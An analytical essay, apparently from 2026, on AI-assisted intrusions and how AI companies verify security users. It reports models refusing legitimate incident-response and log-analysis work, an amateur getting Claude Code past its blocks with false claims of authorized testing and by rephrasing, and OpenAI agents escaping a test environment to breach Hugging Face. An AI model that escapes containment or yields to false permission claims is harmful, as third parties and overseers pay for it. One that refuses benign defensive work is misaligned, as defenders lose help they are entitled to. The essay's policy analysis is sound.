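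The amateur took over the developer's server less than three months after the second announcement. His campaign closely resembled the first case, in which one person also used Claude Code to steal companies' data and estimate how much money it could bring in. This is the kind of attack that a classifier built after August 2025 should have flagged. The classifier may have missed him, flagged him without anyone acting on it, or not been running on his sessions.

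Both promises were about catching attackers, and neither addressed the false claim of permission that had worked in both campaigns and continued to work elsewhere. Ahmed (2026), in *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts*, compares the amateur's story with one from earlier in 2026, when attackers using AI said they were hunting a bug bounty and stole data from the Mexican government.

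### Blocks by default, exceptions for verified users

The companies' main answer to that problem is to block more security work for everyone and lift the blocks for people whose identity and job they have checked. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, conceding that it "can be difficult to tell" whether someone means to defend a system or attack it. Restrictions based on guesses about intent had got in the way of honest work, so OpenAI began to check who was making the request.

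OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, a post from May 2026, gives the example of a user who wants a working demonstration of a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. The example is realistic. Axios reports that a French-speaking hacker of modest skill used an AI tool to turn a React flaw known as React2Shell into an automated system for stealing passwords. He scanned 9,180 machines and took credentials and source code from 54.

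By default, GPT-5.5 wouldn't write the demonstration. Either it offered safer help, such as a program that checks for affected versions, or a filter stopped the exchange. When the filter stopped it, the user got a link to the verification program and advice to "try rephrasing your request". That advice is reasonable for an honest programmer, but the amateur got past most of his blocks by rephrasing.

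For a verified user, the same model wrote the demonstration and ran it against a vulnerable program set up for the purpose, but declined to try it on a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for red teamers and penetration testers, also wrote a program to try it on a live server. The reply that OpenAI printed contained no question about who owned the server. At that level, OpenAI is relying on its vetting of the customer, and the model can't tell whether the target has consented any better than Claude could in February.

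Most of this was in place before OALABS published anything.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| February 5 | OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber |
| May | OpenAI offers GPT-5.5-Cyber to selected defenders and launches Daybreak, its range of security products |
| June 1 | OpenAI requires stronger logins from individuals who use its most permissive cyber models |
| June 16 | OALABS publishes its report |
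| August 10 | OpenAI expands its program for security companies |
| October 6 | Anthropic divides its verification program into three tiers |
| December 15 | Anthropic's stricter key and login rules for the lowest tier take effect |

Anthropic's program probably also predates the report, since its earlier version covered Opus 4.7, a model from April. Nothing links the later measures to this case. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page with the October rules, doesn't mention the case, and both companies were already moving toward such measures.

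### Anthropic's three tiers

Before October, an approved customer got a single level of access. The new tiers separate defensive work from attacks on real systems.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work it allows | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Testing critical systems such as power grids and bank-transfer networks |
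| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual who wants Defense Access goes through Anthropic's identity check, describes the security work and accepts the terms. Organizations supply a legal name, an address and a registration number.

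Red Team Access requires evidence of testing work. An established testing firm can qualify with a recognized accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services and employ at least two testers with professional certificates. It must also provide a recent contract, test report or client reference, with confidential parts removed. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant for Specialized Access.

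In-house and government red teams must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Nothing in the amateur's sessions established such approval. But the team gives this confirmation when it applies, before the tests take place, and the published rules describe no check on individual tests.

Approval normally lets a customer test only its own code, products and infrastructure, and do independent bug bounty research. A security firm needs a second approval to use the program for clients. The firm's own staff must then operate Claude, and clients may receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. The amateur said he was testing other companies for hire, which would break the terms if an approved user did it without the second approval.

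Activities forbidden in every tier include extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, and any request "with stated malicious intent". The ban on extortion would cover the ransom ranking. The rule about stated intent would have caught very little in this case, because the amateur kept claiming to have no malicious intent.

Customers must normally let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse, although some organizations are exempt. Red Team and Specialized customers must also use phishing-resistant logins, in which the second proof of identity, often a hardware key, works only on the genuine website. They must use company-controlled devices, restrict where those devices can send traffic, and run background checks. On Anthropic's developer platform, customers in these two tiers can't use API keys. Defense Access still allows keys that expire within seven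 days, but from December 15 it will allow none and will also require phishing-resistant logins. Anthropic recommends that the customer's software prove its identity each time to get a short-lived pass, so that there is no permanent key for a thief to find.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access whenever it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days.

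### OpenAI's Blue and Red

OpenAI started with two levels of trusted access above its default model and has since renamed them. It launched Daybreak on May 11, according to Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos*, and Trusted Access for Cyber is now part of it. The scheme already included hundreds of organizations and "thousands of individual defenders" that month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches 'Daybreak' to Help Build Secure By Design Software*. In August, OpenAI announced in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) that more security companies would be able to build the models into their products and services.

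OpenAI's *Frontier intelligence for cybersecurity* describes Daybreak's two levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved users general-purpose models that refuse fewer defensive tasks, and Daybreak Red gives them specialized models for exploit development, penetration testing and red teaming. In *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, OpenAI says that most companies should start with Blue and that Red requires separate approval.

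Individual applicants must be at least 18. OpenAI considers their identity, the intended use, the risks and whether they could improve security more widely. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, approved individuals also need hardware security keys. These checks can go wrong for honest people. In the forum post *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user who had been in the program since April describes opening a new account to meet the login rules. The user completed the identity check, but OpenAI still told them that it couldn't verify their identity or that the account was ineligible.

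In May, OpenAI said that its safeguards would continue to block verified defenders from stealing credentials, deploying malware or exploiting third-party systems. Users must also keep to systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. But OpenAI tells developers that its approval "doesn't configure your tools, environment, or engagement scope". It advises customers who build their own agents to compare each sensitive action with the agreed scope, ask a person when the answer is unclear, and keep records. Honest testing firms need this advice because an agent can easily move from a client's machine to someone else's, but the advice does not stop a customer who is the attacker.

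### Whether the amateur could have qualified

The hacker would have had little chance of getting Red Team Access. As far as anyone knows, he had no testing firm, and an invented one would have needed a year-old registration and two certified testers. The other paperwork would have been easier to supply, because Claude had already written him a "PENTEST-REPORT" for each successful target and he had AI-written engagement documents. A reviewer can't easily check a test report with the client's name removed, but can look up a company registration or a tester's certificate.

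He might have gotten into Defense Access, which is open to individuals. He could have shown his own ID. He would also have had to describe his security work, but he had already been giving Claude false descriptions of it for months. The two-day target suggests that Anthropic doesn't investigate these applicants very deeply.

He wouldn't have got everything he wanted, because the tier doesn't cover exploit development or penetration testing. If Anthropic's "validation" of a flaw includes the kind of demonstration available to OpenAI's verified users, he might have obtained working code for some published flaws, but he would still have had to carry out the attack himself. That would have been a serious obstacle, because he had relied on Claude for nearly every step after building the tools. Cisco Talos found that novices struggled to get beyond that stage, according to Axios.

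He would also have had to register the account in his own name. This might not have deterred him, since he gave the same agent his résumé, but it would have made him much easier to stop. A company that knows who a customer is can refuse that person a second account, and the police can ask the company for the name.

The programs are probably better at keeping out amateurs than skilled criminals, some of whom have bounty records or work histories that reviewers would find to be genuine. One of the suspected ShinyHunters hackers in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies he had also broken into and extorted. The same report describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group whose operators included two computer science students. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another.

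### Older models and stolen access

A vetting process, however good, matters only if the model has blocks for it to lift. Anthropic's October page lists the models its program covers now and those it covered before, and Opus 4.5, the amateur's model, is on neither list. Opus 4.5 most likely never had the new default blocks, although Anthropic could have blocked some work on it without offering exceptions. GPT-5.2-Codex fell below the danger rating at which OpenAI's extra checks apply. The amateur could therefore have ignored both programs and carried on as before.

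Anthropic offers some evidence that the stricter defaults work on the models that have them. The hackers in its September report all used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and the company found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos. This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak, because Fable 5 came out in June and was available for less than three of the nine months the report covers, and hackers who could get what they needed from Opus had little reason to switch.

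The amateur usually got in through other people's installations. If the developer had been a verified security professional, a thief who copied a working login would probably have received the relaxed safeguards with it, because Defense Access switches on automatically on an individual plan once Anthropic approves it. His hacking would also have been less conspicuous, since exploits and password searches look odd in a web designer's account but may be common in a security researcher's.

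The amateur used his copied installation for about fifteen weeks. If it had relied on an API key, the newer rules would have made the key expire after seven days, cutting him off early unless he could get back into the server and take the next one. But the installation probably contained a login token and no API key. Phishing-resistant authentication doesn't protect a token that someone has already copied, and the rules on Anthropic's page don't limit how long such a token lasts.

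OpenAI has a measure that fits this theft better, but its published rules require it only for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist model that very few people can use. Before customers can use that model through OpenAI's developer platform, they must list the internet addresses from which requests may come. Such a list would have stopped the developer's installation from working when the amateur moved it from Hetzner to Vultr on February 16. It wouldn't have stopped him during the two weeks before that if he used the agent on the developer's own server.

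Criminals are already interested in verified access. Anthropic reports that some groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programs. The Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies also ran a phishing scheme aimed at identity checks. Victims completed a real check through a fake page, and the criminal captured the verified session. Anthropic doesn't say that anyone has used this method against an AI company, but its own access program relies on a similar check.

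### Whether the companies are at a loss

BGR concluded from the case that OpenAI and Anthropic are "largely at a loss on what to do". It argued that nobody can reliably tell security researchers from criminals, so stricter models would fail the people who defend computer systems, but leaving things as they are could be catastrophic.

The first part of this is right, and OpenAI had said much the same in February. Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos told Axios he had hoped for more protection from the models, but they were "in a tough spot" because they have to serve people who do red teaming for a living. He advised companies not to trust the models' guardrails and to build their own.

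The AI companies do have some idea what to do. A pharmacist can't tell from a request for morphine whether the customer is in pain, and so asks for a prescription. The verification programs take a similar approach, and OpenAI's was four months old when OALABS published its report. BGR omits these programs but mentions that Fable 5 sends risky requests to a weaker model.

Verified access works more like a doctor's licence than a prescription, because it covers everything the holder does until someone revokes it, rather than one patient and one drug. Neither company routinely confirms with a system's owner that a test may go ahead. That might be feasible for large tests, for example by having the client approve a list of addresses before the agent will attack them. It would be slow, and it would work poorly for bug bounty hunters, who often have no individual client to ask.

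BGR is right that the companies haven't solved the problem, but its claim that they are at a loss is wrong. A better criticism is that they apparently applied their remedy only to new models, which left the amateur free to keep using older ones.

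## Whether stricter blocking would have helped

If Anthropic had applied its newer filters to Opus 4.5, the amateur would probably have lost Claude's help as soon as he asked for an exploit. Several security specialists still think tighter blocking is the wrong response to his campaign. In the editor's note to the OALABS report, a reverse engineer named Sergei argued against "further crippling these models". Reverse engineers take programs apart to learn how they work, and Sergei has had to work around mistaken blocks himself. He also thought an attacker could probably run the same kind of campaign with a less restricted model such as Kimi. Kimi is a Chinese open-weight model, which means anyone can download it and run it where its developer can't watch or ban them.

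Uren went further in his newsletter, Seriously Risky Business, arguing from this case that everyday hacking no longer requires a leading model and that keeping dangerous models away from criminals is "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to focus on securing computer systems instead. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) predicts that people will share small models without guardrails, much as unskilled hackers already share ready-made tools.

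These arguments assume that blocking costs defenders a lot and that attackers can easily go elsewhere. There is now some evidence on both.

### The cost to defenders

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, ran into this problem while responding to an attack. From July 9 to 13, 2026, AI agents broke into part of its systems. They turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruding agents left a log of more than 17,000 events, and the company wanted to use AI agents to read it, rebuild the timeline and list the credentials involved. This meant sending real attack commands and exploit code to commercial models, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the commercial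 models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. They say they finished in hours what would usually take days, so the refusals don't seem to have done lasting damage. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. A smaller firm might not have been able to do the same, because a model of that size needs expensive hardware. A commenter on the disclosure asked whether a much smaller Qwen model would be good enough for such firms.

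Anthropic's published list for Fable 5 classes reading logs and studying other people's malware as benign. By that standard, at least some of the Fable refusals look like mistakes, as do the blocks OALABS met while building its log-sorting program. *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, an issue of the AI newsletter The Batch, describes a third case, in which Fable 5's safeguards flagged a team's request for a security scan of a program called OpenWorker. The team tried both Claude Code and Codex, and its letter compares the experience with Hugging Face's.

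These people wanted the model to read records of an attack, write a program for sorting such records, or check software for flaws. None of them needed it to break into someone else's computer, whereas the amateur had Claude run exploits against live machines. A filter could therefore be much stricter about what an agent does to remote systems without being stricter about the subject of hacking in general. This is difficult because exploit code in a log looks the same as exploit code that somebody is about to use, but the filter can also check whether the agent is opening a file or connecting to a stranger's server. Such a filter would still block penetration testers, but verified access exists for them.

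Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. It advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. Applying early for verified access makes sense for the same reason. Verified access covers incident response, but it is of little use to a company that applies on the day of a break-in and waits two days for an answer.

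Anecdotes don't show how often defenders run into blocks, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a rate for real security work. The closest figure comes from Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.5, which failed to help with about 3.5% of dual-use and harmless requests in Claude Code when it had the added safety instructions. That sounds tolerable, but a job usually takes many requests. If each one had an independent 3.5% chance of refusal, the chance of at least one refusal in a job of 20 requests would be

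1 − 0.965²⁰ ≈ 0.51.

At 10% per request, it would be 88%. Refusals aren't independent, because they cluster around certain kinds of work. Fewer jobs would be affected than this suggests, but someone who analyses malware all day would be refused repeatedly. The test measured the model's own refusals, before Anthropic added the wide safety margin on Fable 5.

Honest users can switch models too. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports one developer's claim that Kimi K3 fixed bugs that American models refused to work on. It also reports technology investor David Sacks's argument against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models will do anyway. This is a fair objection to blocking bug fixes, but a weaker one to blocking exploits against live servers, where sending some attackers to a slightly worse tool may still be worthwhile.

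### How good the alternatives are

OALABS predicted that Kimi could probably do the same job. Uren offers some support, citing an independent evaluation that compared Kimi 2.5 with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The evaluators found that Kimi "performs competitively on structured cyber security tasks" but was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Kimi 2.5 came out in late January 2026, just before the amateur took over the developer's server, so he had a weaker alternative from the start. Its weakness at exploiting flaws mattered because he needed working exploits for known flaws, even though he didn't need a model to discover new ones.

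Open-weight models improved quickly after that. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 roughly matched Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in general ability, which would put it ahead of the model the amateur used. ThreatCluster's *China's GLM-5.2 AI Model Matches US Cybersecurity Tools, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) describes a test by the security company Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 reportedly rivalled Claude Mythos. The test covered only one kind of flaw, in which a website lets a user open someone else's records by changing an identifier in the request. It is weak evidence that GLM-5.2 can match Mythos at a long intrusion into a well-defended network. But the amateur attacked poorly defended systems, so a substitute model would only need to be good enough to breach systems like those.

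In June, Uren still thought that attackers couldn't simply ask an open-weight model to run a fully automated campaign. By September, some attackers were doing almost exactly that.

### The autumn campaigns

Several of the autumn campaigns used Cairn, a free, open-source program that directs AI agents. The user supplies a starting point and a goal, and Cairn repeatedly has a model choose a step, carries it out and records the result until it reaches the goal or runs out of options. Its developer says it was not meant for attacks. Cairn relies on a separate AI model and can work with models from different companies, so finding it on a criminal's server doesn't show that the criminal has stopped using Claude or GPT.

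The clearest example of a campaign without American models is an apparent espionage operation. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reports findings about it from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Chinese-speaking attackers ran 25 operations, 13 on GLM 5.2 and 12 on two versions of DeepSeek V4, and neither family of models refused anything. The attackers still told the models that every job was authorized testing, and each operation produced a file declaring that the client had approved it. Cairn's standard instructions already told the models not to refuse, so it isn't clear that the false claim made any difference.

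Sela (2026), in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, describes a card thief who used three open-source agent programs. The thief took at least 600,000 unexpired card records from two companies and planted card-stealing code on the websites of five. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan*, the thief used Claude models as well as the open-weight models DeepSeek and GLM.

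Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, read Sela's account and looked for similar systems. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) explains that many users had left their Cairn control panels open to anyone on the internet. More than 20 of the panels looked malicious, and one Chinese-speaking group appeared to run 14 of them. Many others seemed to belong to legitimate red teams, whose open panels exposed their clients' weaknesses. According to *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, the most active hacker broke into websites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long.

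| Campaign in 2026 | Targets | Break-ins | Models reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apparent espionage, August and September | At least 19 organizations | 10 organizations | GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 |
| Card theft from retailers, September 10–15 | 105 attack projects | At least 27 companies | Claude, DeepSeek and GLM |
| Attacks on online shops, from September 25 | More than 1,200 sites | More than 100 companies | Apparently DeepSeek and Claude Code |

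Fagerland put the cost of the third campaign at about $5,000, or $50 per successful break-in. Sela's figure of $25 seems to be the cost of attacking a company, whether or not the attack worked. About one in four of the thief's projects succeeded, so on that basis a break-in would have cost roughly $100. Either way, the models cost too little to deter a criminal who expects to sell thousands of card numbers.

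The mention of Claude Code in the third campaign leaves unclear whether the hacker used a Claude model, because Claude Code is an agent program that users can connect to another company's model. Deepwatch describes suspected Chinese state hackers who did something similar, using DeepSeek for the reasoning and Claude Code to run commands. If the hacker in Fagerland's account did the same, he used no Claude model, and no filter at Anthropic could have stopped him.

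Another Chinese-speaking attacker had access to the American products but mostly ignored them. Unit 42 found that this person ran DeepSeek through an open-source program called Hermes, gave it orders over Telegram, and did some of the exploitation by hand. Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack* adds that the attacker also tried four other Chinese model families. The attacker sent Claude Code only ten messages, mostly to check that the connection worked.

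Other attackers stayed with the commercial products, as the hackers in Cisco Talos's study mostly did. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* describes an attacker, probably a ransomware criminal, who relied on Claude Code while breaking into six organizations in late June, after OALABS had published its report. The card thief in Sela's account had access to DeepSeek and GLM but still used Claude for part of the work. He may have found Claude better, or had no reason to leave because it rarely refused his requests.

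So attackers can switch models, and some have. There is weaker evidence that all of them would switch, or that they would lose nothing by switching. The espionage group's success with GLM and DeepSeek is poor evidence of what the amateur could have done with them, because the group's members were not beginners. They had built their own version of Cairn with an added set of exploitation skills, and they started one job with VPN addresses and shared passwords that someone had already gathered.

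According to Help Net Security, the researchers think attackers could also fall back on older models. The companies control those models when they are their own. Anthropic can filter or withdraw Opus 4.5, for example, but nobody can recall a copy of GLM-5.2 that someone has already downloaded.

### What a block might have done to this hacker

A skilled attacker who is blocked can write the missing code or switch to another model. A block would have hindered the amateur more, because Claude was doing most of the technical work. Without its help at the exploit stage, he would have had a list of vulnerable machines and perhaps little idea how to break into them.

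To carry on with an open-weight model, he would have had to pick one, find somewhere to run it and connect it to an agent program. This isn't very difficult, but he used Claude for most tasks of that difficulty, and it could have helped with this one too. Installing another company's model is ordinary technical work, which a hacking filter isn't designed to block. By autumn the task had also become easier. The attackers in the espionage campaign often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal, about as much as the amateur gave Claude.

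He would also have had to pay for the computing, which he had avoided by using someone else's Claude account. At Fagerland's estimate of $50 per break-in, breaching 14 companies would have cost him about $700. That might have put off a young man with no confirmed income from his crimes, unless he stole access to the new model as well.

From the evidence, I think a firm block in February would have delayed the hacker and perhaps discouraged him, but could not have been relied on to end his hacking.

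Even delaying an attacker who relies on published flaws helps somewhat, because system owners keep installing updates, which leaves fewer easy targets.

Stricter blocking can drive attackers to other models, and a provider can investigate and ban only the attackers who use its own. If an attacker moves to a model on his own hardware, the provider no longer gets any evidence of what he does. Attackers who rent an open-weight model from a hosting service are easier to watch, but if one host bans them they can go to another. Little would have been lost in the amateur's case, since nothing suggests that Anthropic was using the evidence it had. A company that reviews its accounts well loses more when it drives attackers away, although blocks also help it decide which accounts to review.

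Some of the existing safeguards did stop him. Claude's refusal to go after a family's private accounts held, and the published reports don't mention him trying another model instead. One hacker in the Talos study, however, switched to an uncensored model after a refusal. Two cases are too few to show how often users give up after a refusal.

### What the victims could have done

The reported break-ins relied on flaws that were already public, so the victims could have closed those routes by installing updates or taking the vulnerable services off the internet. The best argument for Uren's position is that these measures would have worked against any attacker, whichever model he used.

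The autumn campaigns support the same conclusion. Zorz reports that Unit 42 concluded AI had increased the number of attacks without making them more complex. The espionage group's ways in included weak passwords, faulty login checks and old published flaws. ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) describes the entry methods in a November campaign as "nothing exotic". They included React2Shell, the flaw that a hacker in the Talos study had used by August.

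Most targets in the largest campaign also avoided a breach. The hacker whom Fagerland watched had tried more than 1,200 sites by mid-October and broken into roughly one in twelve, though some of the other attempts may still have been running. The victims' losses varied widely. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the hacker had reached only a separate site with product support information.

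Updates alone won't protect a company from a flaw it doesn't know it has, and AI agents can try many more routes than a person can. Willison (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that attacks at the speed of AI agents make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes, any day of the week. Alerts this quick could make a real difference, because the successful break-ins in Fagerland's case typically took about 23 hours of probing, according to Claims Journal.

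Companies could also have left the amateur less to take by keeping fewer passwords and keys on their servers and letting those servers read less customer data. Encryption helps even after a break-in, as it did for the owner of the bitcoin wallet. Backups matter too, because in the campaign that Sela describes, an agent's cleanup routine destroyed a victim's data.

Uren admits that better security across governments and businesses will be "a heavy lift". Many small companies have nobody whose job is to install updates, and some depend on suppliers. The engine maker Cummins, another company in Fagerland's case, said the affected website belonged to an outside vendor. People whose card numbers and personal records are stolen can't patch the systems that hold them. They depend on the companies that hold the data and, when the attacker uses a commercial model, on the company that runs the model.

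Stricter blocking can also hinder these repairs, as the team that tried to scan OpenWorker found. A small company that wants an AI agent to look for holes in its own website makes requests much like the amateur's. But it can prove that it controls the site, for example by placing a file there that the AI company specifies. With such a check, the agent could test only that site, and no one would have to judge the user's intentions.
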